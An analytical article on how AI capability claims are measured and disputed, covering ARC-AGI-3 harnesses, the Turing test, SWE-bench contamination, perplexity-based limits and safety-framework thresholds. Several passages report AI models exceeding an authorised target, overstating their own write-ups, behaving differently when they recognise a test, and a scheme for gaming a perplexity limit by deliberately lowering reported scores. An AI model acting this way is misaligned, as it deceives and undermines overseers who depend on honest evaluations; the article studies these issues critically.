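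The main fault in Meta's claim was that the chat version users voted on wasn't the model Meta had released. More votes would not have fixed this, though users may really have preferred the chat version and it could have kept its rating.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In 2026 a similar dispute arose over the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). To play them, a language model needs a harness, the software that shows it each screen, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember.

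OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, and the company attributed much of this low score to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, in which the model summarises old material instead of losing it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

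The two settings tripled the score on the same set of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* makes the gain look almost fivefold because it compares the 38.3% with the 7.8%, which comes from a separate, semi-private set of games.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings that any customer can switch on, but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it. A test with Duke University supports this distinction. The Decoder reports that, with a hand-made harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

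Specialised harnesses can produce very high scores. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. Their harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. If a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, so part of the score comes from selection. They disclosed this rule, but a single run would be easier to compare with OpenAI's 38.3%.

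ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other, the provider adapter, uses the company's own features for managing memory, such as retained reasoning and compaction. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark with the standard harness in September and 99.9% with the adapter.

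OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without naming the harness in that sentence. Many reports then compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses and admitted that her own outlet had made the same comparison. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

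Constantin's best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none, far above its best score with the standard harness. Her headline still overstates the case, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two memory features in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3%, though on different games. As with the persona prompt, a good setup helped the stronger model much more.

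The adapter was also cheaper, because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to repeat it. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, while the 62.7% run cost $26,098. The 99.9% was the best score from several adapter runs at different levels of reasoning effort. The other runs in the published table at medium effort or above scored between 98.4% and 98.6%, so choosing the best added only about a percentage point.

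By November, scores with the adapter were so high that they barely distinguished the leading models. The table uses figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, except Claude Fable 5.2's higher score, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

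On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest with the adapter and Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest with the standard harness, so each model's developer could truthfully advertise first place. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions" and that it labels every result with the harness used. Its summary table doesn't follow this policy, since it lists GPT-6.2's 100% in a single ARC-AGI-3 column without naming the harness. Fable's 97.7% comes from the same column, and we infer that it was obtained with the adapter from how far it exceeds the model's score with the standard harness.

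### What a system does and what it can do

Many of these disputes confuse what a system does in ordinary use with what it can do under the best elicitation. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing budget and other help that draw out a system's full ability.

It isn't always obvious which setup is the default. ARC Prize's standard harness is the plainer of the two, but nobody uses GPT-6.2 Astra that way. OpenAI argues that its customers get retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. On that view, the adapter measures ordinary use, and the standard harness puts every model at the same artificial disadvantage.

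A product claim should describe the default version and settings, because people who download a model or pay for a subscription want to know how well the version they get will perform. Meta's score of 1417 did not do this. A score that depends on a special setup can still be useful to customers if they can get the same setup and the company says what it costs.

For scientific claims, the right setup depends more on what is being claimed. One well-tested setup is enough to show that a machine can pass for a person in a five-minute chat, so Jones and Bergen were entitled to use the best prompt they could find, provided they described it fully and tested it on new people, which they did. Comparing two models is harder. Identical prompts and tools can favour whichever model they happen to suit, while results from each model's best setup may partly reflect how much effort went into finding it.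 Reporting both, as ARC Prize does, is probably the best available option.

The right setup for a safety test depends on whether the claim is about ability or behaviour. A claim about how often a model misbehaves in normal use should be tested under the same settings as normal use. OpenAI's launch post reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs of one test, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The sentence reporting these results doesn't specify whether Astra also ran without safeguards, which makes the comparison less clear.

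To support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, testers need to use the best setup they can, because people who want that ability will look for the setup that brings it out. A weak setup can greatly understate what a model can do. On the same public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3%, 38.3% or 95.35% depending on the software around it, with the model itself unchanged. If these had been tests of a dangerous skill, a company that stopped after the 13.3% result might have declared the model safe.

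Some help that would undermine a claim about general intelligence is legitimate in a safety evaluation. A harness that works on one known task and fails on every other is weak evidence of general ability, but an attacker may need only that task. Repeated attempts also matter, because an attacker may need only one success. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, which is dangerous if the attacker can recognise the success.

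Testers can't prove that they have found the best setup, but a score that is still rising as they add effort suggests that they haven't. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 54.8%, 59.3% and then 62.7% at the highest level, so a higher score may have been possible. Spending limits can hide such gains. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but the Astra runs at medium effort and above cost between $17,332 and $48,090. A tester who kept to the cap would have had to stop early or use fewer games.

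A score that has levelled off is more reassuring, but only about the setup tested. More reasoning raised Astra's score by 24 points in the standard harness, and a different way of handling its memory raised it by another 34 with no reasoning effort. A safety report should therefore list the kinds of help the testers tried and how much of each they provided.

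## What passing a test shows about the ability behind it

Even people who accept GPT-4.5's 73% can disagree about the test's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. For example, an arithmetic exam with wordy questions may partly measure reading, and marking it more carefully won't fix that.

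One way to check whether a test measures an ability is to change something unrelated to that ability and see whether the score moves. In a Turing test, a few paragraphs of prompt describing a slangy 19-year-old doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model any better at reasoning. Another check is whether the test ranks systems sensibly. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o without a persona. Both results show that the score doesn't measure only intelligence.

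People also disagree about which ability the test is meant to detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that the term "Turing test" sometimes refers to behavioural tests for "mind, or thought, or intelligence". A machine might have one of these without the others.

### From "could not tell" to "intelligent"

The argument from a pass to intelligence has three steps:

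1. The judges could not tell the machine's replies from a person's, so the replies were like a person's.
2. The replies were like a person's in these games, so they would be in any conversation.
3. Only an intelligent system could reply like a person in any conversation.

Judges can miss a real difference. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an interrogator who chose GPT-4.5 over a real person with 87% confidence because of its "human vibes". Joseph Weizenbaum saw an early form of this problem with ELIZA in the 1960s. His secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. The habit of reading understanding into a program's output became known as the ELIZA effect.

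The interrogators who found ELIZA too rude to be an AI made nearly the opposite mistake. To them, "human" meant little more than "unlike the chatbots I know", whereas Weizenbaum's secretary had no chatbots to compare it with. ELIZA's replies still follow the same kind of rules, but the verdict also depends on judges' expectations of computers, which have changed.

In his 1985 essay "Can Machines Think?", the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a few games can show how a machine would handle any conversation, provided that the questions are well chosen and may come from anywhere in human life. In the sentence "The officials refused the protesters a permit because they feared violence", a reader needs to know something about officials and protesters to work out that "they" are the officials. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" are the protesters. Dennett reasoned that nobody could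 prepare a machine for every such question, so a machine that copes with unrestricted questioning must be able to do many other intelligent things.

Jones and Bergen's rules were close to what Dennett wanted, since interrogators could ask almost anything, but only 12% of games included the kind of questioning he had in mind, a test of knowledge or reasoning. Language models also challenge Dennett's argument in a way that was hard to foresee in 1985. Their training covers a large share of everything people have published, which is about as near as anyone has come to preparing a machine for every question. Today's models can do many other intelligent things, but the evidence for that comes from testing them on those things directly.

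In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block argued that passing a conversation test does not prove a machine is intelligent. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up each line as needed. All the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the replies. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, summarizes the argument as showing that such a machine could pass without "genuine cognition or generalization".

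The size of the table of stored replies depends on the length of the game. Suppose, very conservatively, that an interrogator has 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn. A game with four questions, about the median in the five-minute experiments, needs roughly 10<sup>12</sup> replies. At 30 characters each, they would take up 30 terabytes and fit on a few hard drives. A game with 40 questions needs 10<sup>120</sup> replies, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

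Block is right that behaviour alone can't prove intelligence, because how a system produces the behaviour also matters. But his objection doesn't explain any actual pass. LLaMA's 405 billion parameters take up about 0.8 terabytes in the usual format, too little even for the small table, so the model must be composing its replies by some more general method. The Turing test can't settle whether that method counts as thinking. King's E-Lab's *From Imitation to Insight*, a report on a Cambridge conference about successors to the test, calls for tests of how systems learn and reason as well as whether they convince. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI does not think or reason as people do and that researchers need better ways to measure what it does.

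### Humanlikeness or thinking

Pantsar (2025) observes in *Intelligence is not deception* that reports of programs passing the Turing test have had relatively little effect. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) makes the same point about the popular version of the test, which "went whooshing by" while daily life carried on. This is only weak evidence that the test doesn't measure what the public thought it did, since large changes can take years to follow from a new ability.

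Ben Bergen, who ran the GPT-4.5 experiment with Cameron Jones, now thinks the Turing test is no longer about raw brainpower, because machines already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people. "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," he told UC San Diego. The models won by making the mistakes a person would make, and he doubts that Turing had this kind of intelligence in mind. That last point is debatable, because Turing expected a machine to get sums wrong on purpose.

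Bergen also separates the ability to seem human from the ability to work out how to seem human. He thinks the models have the first and perhaps much less of the second. The experiment gives a rough measure of each. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when it played a character that people had designed, but 36% when it mostly had to find its own approach. The lower figure is more relevant to whether a model can plan a deception by itself.

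Temtsin and colleagues still consider the Turing test a measure of thinking, as long as experimenters run it strictly. They believe a pass would be evidence of human-like intelligence and could help decide legal questions, such as the dispute between Microsoft and OpenAI over what "artificial general intelligence" means in a $13 billion contract. They argue that nobody can fairly dismiss the test until someone has carried out Turing's instructions.

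The best reason to agree with them is Dennett's point that an interrogator with unlimited time can ask the questions that expose a shallow program. But following Turing's instructions closely doesn't show that his game measures thinking, and two details of their paper give some reason to doubt that it does. They rejected any chatbot that admitted to being a bot or avoided giving a gender, so an honest machine would have been excluded however well it thought. They also cite ELIZA's win over newer chatbots as an example of what the test can reveal, but it is at least as good an example of a test ranking systems by something other than intelligence.

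The two views may conflict less than they seem to, because Bergen is describing games of five and 15 minutes, while Temtsin's group has in mind games with no time limit. A short chat can test little besides conversational style. Finding out whether a long one measures more would require giving a strong model a well-chosen persona and letting skilled interrogators question it for as long as they liked.

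Both sides also see the game as a measure of deception. Its construct validity is much better for this purpose, because it directly tests whether a machine can pass for a person in a chat. Jones calls it "a game about lying for the models", and Temtsin and colleagues suggest using it as a warning that a chatbot could take advantage of people.

### Six tasks without a right answer

The largest recent study of imitation does not address intelligence. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Nature Human Behaviour, 26 October 2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI agents on six tasks. They then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In most tests, a judge saw one answer or one finished conversation and decided whether a human or a machine had produced it. Half the answers came from humans.

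| Task | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged machine | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning an image | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Associating one word with another | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Holding a conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Naming an image's main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Naming three objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Looking around an image (eye movements) | 63% | 50% | 57% |

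The judges did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The machines still fell short of people, since judges called 54% of machine captions human, compared with 67% of human-written ones. GPT-4 and real people got the same two figures in the two-party test of 2024. Zhang and colleagues write that AI is "approaching" the ability to pass, which is fair.

Machine answers can differ detectably from human ones even when people see no difference. The AI judges that detected these differences were mostly simple statistical classifiers trained on labelled examples. The caption judge correctly identified 72% of human captions and 83% of machine captions without looking at the images. For word associations, the AI judge caught 91% of machine answers, while people caught 47%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Can You Spot the Bot?*

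The comparison was slightly unfair to people, who had no training. When the researchers gave a classifier only as many examples as people had seen in a practice round, people did better on captions and colours. The classifier still did better on word associations, objects and eye movements, and the two were about even on conversation.

The human judges in the eye-movement test may not have known what to look for. When the researchers showed them a gaze path that belonged to a different image, they did no better than chance. They noticed absurd paths, such as one that stayed on a single random spot, 82% of the time. Passing a test with judges like these shows only that a machine's eye movements are not absurd.

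The study also compared models' accuracy with their ability to imitate people. On captions, a model called GIT scored higher for accuracy than one called BLIP, but BLIP passed for human more often. Zhang and colleagues explain how this can happen with the example of a dog so well hidden that people take it for a wolf. A machine that also says "wolf" is wrong, but it gives the answer a person would. One of the best object detectors was also the best at imitating people, but high accuracy doesn't guarantee good imitation, or vice versa.

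In the conversation task, judges who read exchanges between two machines thought Blenderbot, an older chatbot from Meta, was human 67% of the time. Real people talking to each other were judged human 64% of the time. Blenderbot also imitated people slightly better than ChatGPT-3.5, though few would call Blenderbot the more capable system. Yet the classifier identified Blenderbot as a machine more easily than any other language model.

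When judges could ask their own questions in a live game, they identified GPT-3.5-Turbo every time. This may be partly because it sometimes answered personal or unsafe questions by saying it was an AI. In a follow-up with 28 people and 188 trials, LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled fooled some judges. The follow-up changed both the model and the safeguards, so it can't show how much each mattered.

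The researchers also asked the human players to pretend to be machines, and judges again identified everyone correctly. The players' failure to pass as machines didn't show that they couldn't think. Turing had conceded that a machine, too, might think and still fail to pass as human.

Jones and Bergen had no specialist judges, but another study recruited 33 AI experts. They recognised machine answers more often than other people did, but were no better at recognising human ones. They judged ready-made answers, so the study doesn't show how much better they would do in a live game. Many of the AI agents are also old by now. The newest include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and better models would probably be harder to detect.

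### Replacing the question

In August 2026 Hernandez-Orallo, Collins and colleagues, in *The next Turing tests*, an article in Science, proposed to stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a person. Researchers gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, as CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) summarises the argument, but its focus on human-like intelligence still shapes talk of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The article suggests building evaluations around three other considerations:

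- Diversity: whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role, instead of a place on one ladder leading to human level and beyond.
- Partnership: whether working with AI makes people more capable over the long term, or leaves them dependent and less skilled.
- Systemicity: whether a use of AI benefits society overall, including people other than the user.

Assessing suitability for a specific job would improve many threshold claims, because it is much easier to check than intelligence. Testing partnership requires experiments on people as well as models, such as METR's trial of how AI tools affected programmers' speed. Systemicity is the hardest to test before release, since the wider effects depend on how millions of people use the system. If the worry is that a model could help to make a weapon, a safety evaluation still has to test whether it can, even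 if the model's profile suits some other role.

### An automated research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", a standard that compares a machine with a kind of person, much as the Turing test does. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set the target a year earlier. *OpenAI's Plan* (Harvey, 2025) reported the goals as an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. When it announced success, OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

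Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded itself, and that its evidence was mostly about spending. One published figure was 3.1 workdays of agent work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents and gives little indication of how many researchers they could replace. Heavy use is decent evidence that the agents are useful, but it doesn't show that they work at the level of an intern, since people also use search engines heavily.

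Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that when OpenAI announced the news, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also published a warning about the dangers of faster AI progress and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

In November the company reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents had completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

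The November figure of 46% on half-day tasks is consistent with the September claim about tasks of a few days. The September definition allows human direction, which the November figure excludes, and requires only that the system can do some tasks of that length, without specifying a success rate. But the November figure does show how modest the September claim was. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5 in METR's data, 46% at three hours implies about 14% at three working days. That is a rough guess based on a different set of tasks, and human direction would raise the success rate.

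The 46% figure is a limited measure of ability because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. The comparison in OpenAI's announcement is also hard to judge without a figure for human interns. It would understate the agents' ability if an intern working alone would finish 40% of the same tasks, and overstate it if the intern would finish 90%.

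The research group Epoch AI ran a test much closer to the goal for 2028. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results partly measure memory.

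Epoch's result is compatible with both of OpenAI's claims. Nobody expects an intern to invent a new training method, and an agent can be very useful at defined tasks without having good ideas. The comparison was also demanding, because the baseline was a method that researchers had published and left out their many ideas that failed. An ordinary researcher with the same budget might well have achieved less than 15%. The test involved only one method and few models, but anyone who cites the "research intern" as proof that AI can now do AI research should still have to explain Epoch's result. How the result affects safety thresholds on AI research depends on whether a threshold describes doing defined tasks or coming up with new ideas.

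### SWE-bench Verified

A test that measures the right thing at first can later stop doing so. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real problems from open-source software projects and runs automatic tests on its solutions. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after paying programmers to remove faulty problems. In February 2026 the company said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

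Memorised problems raise the score and faulty tests lower it, so a believable score could result from two errors that offset each other. The problem is worse near the top of the scale. Suppose 10% of the problems have tests that reject every solution except the one the project originally adopted. An excellent programmer who has never seen the answers would score about 90%. A model that scores 96% has probably remembered some of the answers, in which case the last few points of progress measure memory rather than programming ability.

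Writing new test problems would prevent memorisation for a while. The Turing test is less vulnerable to memorisation because each interrogator makes up new questions. But published transcripts can still end up in training data, and developers can tune a persona to whatever judges currently believe about AI.

### Limits set by perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that Pachocki came up with the suggested measure, perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text.

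A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each word before seeing it. If the words that actually come next had probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, then

perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

A lower perplexity is better. If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words.

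Perplexity on human writing is an attractive measure because it is inexpensive and needs no judges or hand-picked pass mark. It also keeps falling smoothly as models improve, so it has no 100% ceiling. Its weakness is construct validity. It measures how well a model predicts what people write, including their errors, which is closer to Bergen's humanlikeness than to skill at any dangerous task. It is also an awkward basis for a limit on exceeding human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even a small version of GPT-3 predicted the next word better than people did, yet nobody considered that model superhuman in any important way.

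Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He had co-written the 2020 paper that showed how predictably the logarithm of perplexity falls as models grow. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks such as programming. This training can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company near its limit could keep improving its models that way.

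Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own interest in which measure is adopted, but the complaint about gaming is easy to confirm. Companies usually want to score well on a test, but a limit would give them a reason to score poorly. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 80%. Its developer could lower the reported probability to 40% and spread the rest thinly over other words. The perplexity for that word would double, from 1.25 to 2.5, but the word would still be the model's first choice and its answers would stay the same.

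Auditors could look for such tricks, or add tests of what models can do. But the results of those tests depend on elicitation, and a company that hopes to stay under a limit has little reason to search for the setup in which its model performs best.

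## Crossed, not crossed, or cannot be ruled out: thresholds in safety frameworks

A company that tests a model against a capability threshold can reach one of three conclusions, which headlines often confuse:

- Over: the model has the dangerous ability. This is a rule-in claim.
- Under: the model lacks the ability. This is a rule-out claim.
- Cannot be ruled out: the tests do not show that the model is under the threshold, though they may not show that it is over it either. If the company applies the stronger safeguards anyway, it has made a precautionary classification.

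A claim that a model has crossed a threshold needs a convincing demonstration. If the threshold is breaking into a well-protected computer system without human help, a model that does this under realistic conditions has crossed it, no matter how many other tests it fails. Testers still have to check that the model didn't remember the answer from its training data, and if the threshold refers to "many" systems, the model has to succeed more than once.

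The claim that a model has not crossed a threshold is harder to support. Besides good elicitation, testers need a test that a model over the threshold would probably pass. They also have to decide how to score refusals. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model answered 38 of 60 questions about practical biology correctly (63%), well below the company's indicative mark of 80%. But it refused or sidestepped another 16, and counting those as correct raises its score to 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) confirms that the company counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it, which weakens a finding that the model is below the threshold.

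A company needs much less evidence to say it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold than to say that the model has or has not crossed it. The company may be unable to rule it out because the model is very capable or because the tests are poor, and a company with no tests could say the same about any model.

### When to add safeguards without proof

A company can have good reason to add safeguards even if the model is probably under the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over it, *H* the harm that the safeguards would prevent in that case, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. Adding them costs *C* whatever the truth is. Leaving them out costs nothing if the model is under the threshold and *H* if it is over, which averages *p* × *H*. The company should therefore add them when

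*p* × *H* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *H* shows that the safeguards are justified when the probability is above *C*/*H*. If the harm would be a thousand times the cost, a probability just above one in a thousand is enough.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The harm would be $1 billion and the safeguards cost $20 million, so the company should add them if there is more than a 2% chance that the model is over the threshold. Before testing, the company puts that chance at 5%. It then runs a test that 80% of models over the threshold would pass, as would 10% of models under it. With poor elicitation, only 40% of models over the threshold would pass.

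| Evidence | Chance of being over | Average harm without safeguards | Add safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 5% | $50 million | Yes |
| Model fails the test | 1.2% | $12 million | No |
| Model fails after poor elicitation | 3.4% | $34 million | Yes |
| Model passes the test | 30% | $296 million | Yes |

A model that passes the test is still more likely to be under the threshold than over it, yet the case for safeguards is overwhelming. A company can therefore treat a model as dangerous without believing that it probably is. A model's failure on the test justifies leaving the safeguards out only if the elicitation was good and the model was unlikely to be over the threshold to begin with. If the company had started with a 30% probability that the model was over the threshold, instead of 5%, a failure in the well-run test would have lowered it only to 8.7%, far above the 2% limit.

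Real companies can't estimate these quantities so precisely. Anthropic's policy in 2025 reached a similar result by putting the burden of proof on the claim that a capability could be ruled out. Anthropic said the stronger standard applied if a model reached a threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below it.

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter standard than it had used for any earlier model. The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it did not yet know whether the model's abilities "actually require the protections". It did rule out the need for the next level up, so the same announcement contained both a precautionary classification and a rule-out claim.

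Biology was the main concern. In one trial reported in the Opus 4 system card, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model without its safeguards scored 63%, about two and a half times as much. Each average had a margin of 13 points either way, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. Anthropic judged the result too close to the threshold to rule out that the model had crossed it.

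Being able to write a good plan doesn't show that someone can make a weapon. The trial with 153 novices later that year, in which Opus 4 was one of the models available, found no significant effect of model access on completing laboratory work. This result doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake, because the decision rule requires the company to act on what it knows at the time.

The ASL-3 filters blocked extended help with making such weapons, but not single facts that anyone could look up. More than 100 security measures protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. One limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such large files and might get caught. The filters needed extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic still thought it worth gaining experience with these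 measures before they became essential, and said it might relax them if it later found that Opus 4 was under the threshold.

Critics pointed out that Anthropic had loosened its commitments before the launch. In its 2023 policy, the company had promised to define the tests for the next level, ASL-4, before training a model that reached ASL-3. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported that later versions omitted this promise. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to a change Anthropic made about a week before the release. ASL-3 security no longer had to protect model weights from theft by employees who already had access to systems that handle them.

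The two changes don't affect whether Opus 4 was over the threshold, but they do affect what people should conclude from the label, since "released under ASL-3" committed Anthropic to less in May 2025 than it would have under the earlier wording. The timing of the security change looks particularly bad, because Anthropic relaxed the requirement days before having to meet it. The company may have had a sound technical reason, since insiders are very hard to stop, but it should expect suspicion.

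### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful vulnerabilities and ways to exploit them.

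In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its models' hacking scores had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for another model in November. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, the company said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold. The first model it treated that way was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

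The reasoning depended on tests of necessary skills. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm, concluded that all of them required advanced exploits, automation of the attack from start to finish, and consistent performance, and matched each skill with a test. It calls excelling in these tests "necessary but not sufficient". Failing any of them supports a finding of "under", because the model lacks something it would need. A model that passes all three might still be unable to attack a real, well-defended target, so that result supports only "cannot be ruled out".

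GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI had ruled out its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, because it was not consistent enough. The company measured consistency with CVE-Bench, a set of attacks on web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. With 34 problems and three attempts at each, the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts. That could easily be luck, so if OpenAI judged consistency by this score alone, its verdict was weakly supported.

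Another test gives better evidence of a real advance. In OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios, while GPT-5.2-Codex completed eight. A scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, which is a sensible rule when attackers can keep trying. The networks had less active defence and fewer distractions than real ones, so success in them is less alarming.

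Outside tests gave mixed results, so "cannot be ruled out" is a fair description. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than its predecessor at simulated network attacks (86% versus 68%) but slightly worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (72% versus 75%). The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which involve long, multi-stage attacks.

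Sam Altman was less careful and called the model the first to hit "high" for cybersecurity. Anyone who heard only that would think the company had claimed that the model crossed the threshold.

In the same system card, OpenAI ruled out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which is the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. On two internal tests, the model did about as well as its predecessors or slightly worse. These results reasonably support the claim that it was no closer to the threshold than the earlier models, provided that OpenAI was right about those models.

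### The dispute under California's SB 53

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the safeguards were meant to stop a model rated High from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

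OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that these safeguards were needed only if High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

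Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the field in tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any unclear rules before the release. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law essentially requires only that a company choose a plan and follow it.

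OpenAI applied two standards of proof to the same model. It treated the model as over the cybersecurity threshold because the evidence couldn't rule that out, but as lacking the autonomy capability because the evidence hadn't demonstrated it. If the cybersecurity standard had also applied to autonomy, a company without a definitive test of autonomy would have found it hard to avoid the extra safeguards.

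The legal question still depends on what the framework required. No company can prove beyond doubt that a model lacks an ability, so the Midas Project was asking for a lot if it wanted definitive proof. But a framework should specify the standard of proof for each condition in advance. Otherwise the company can choose the more convenient standard after seeing the results.

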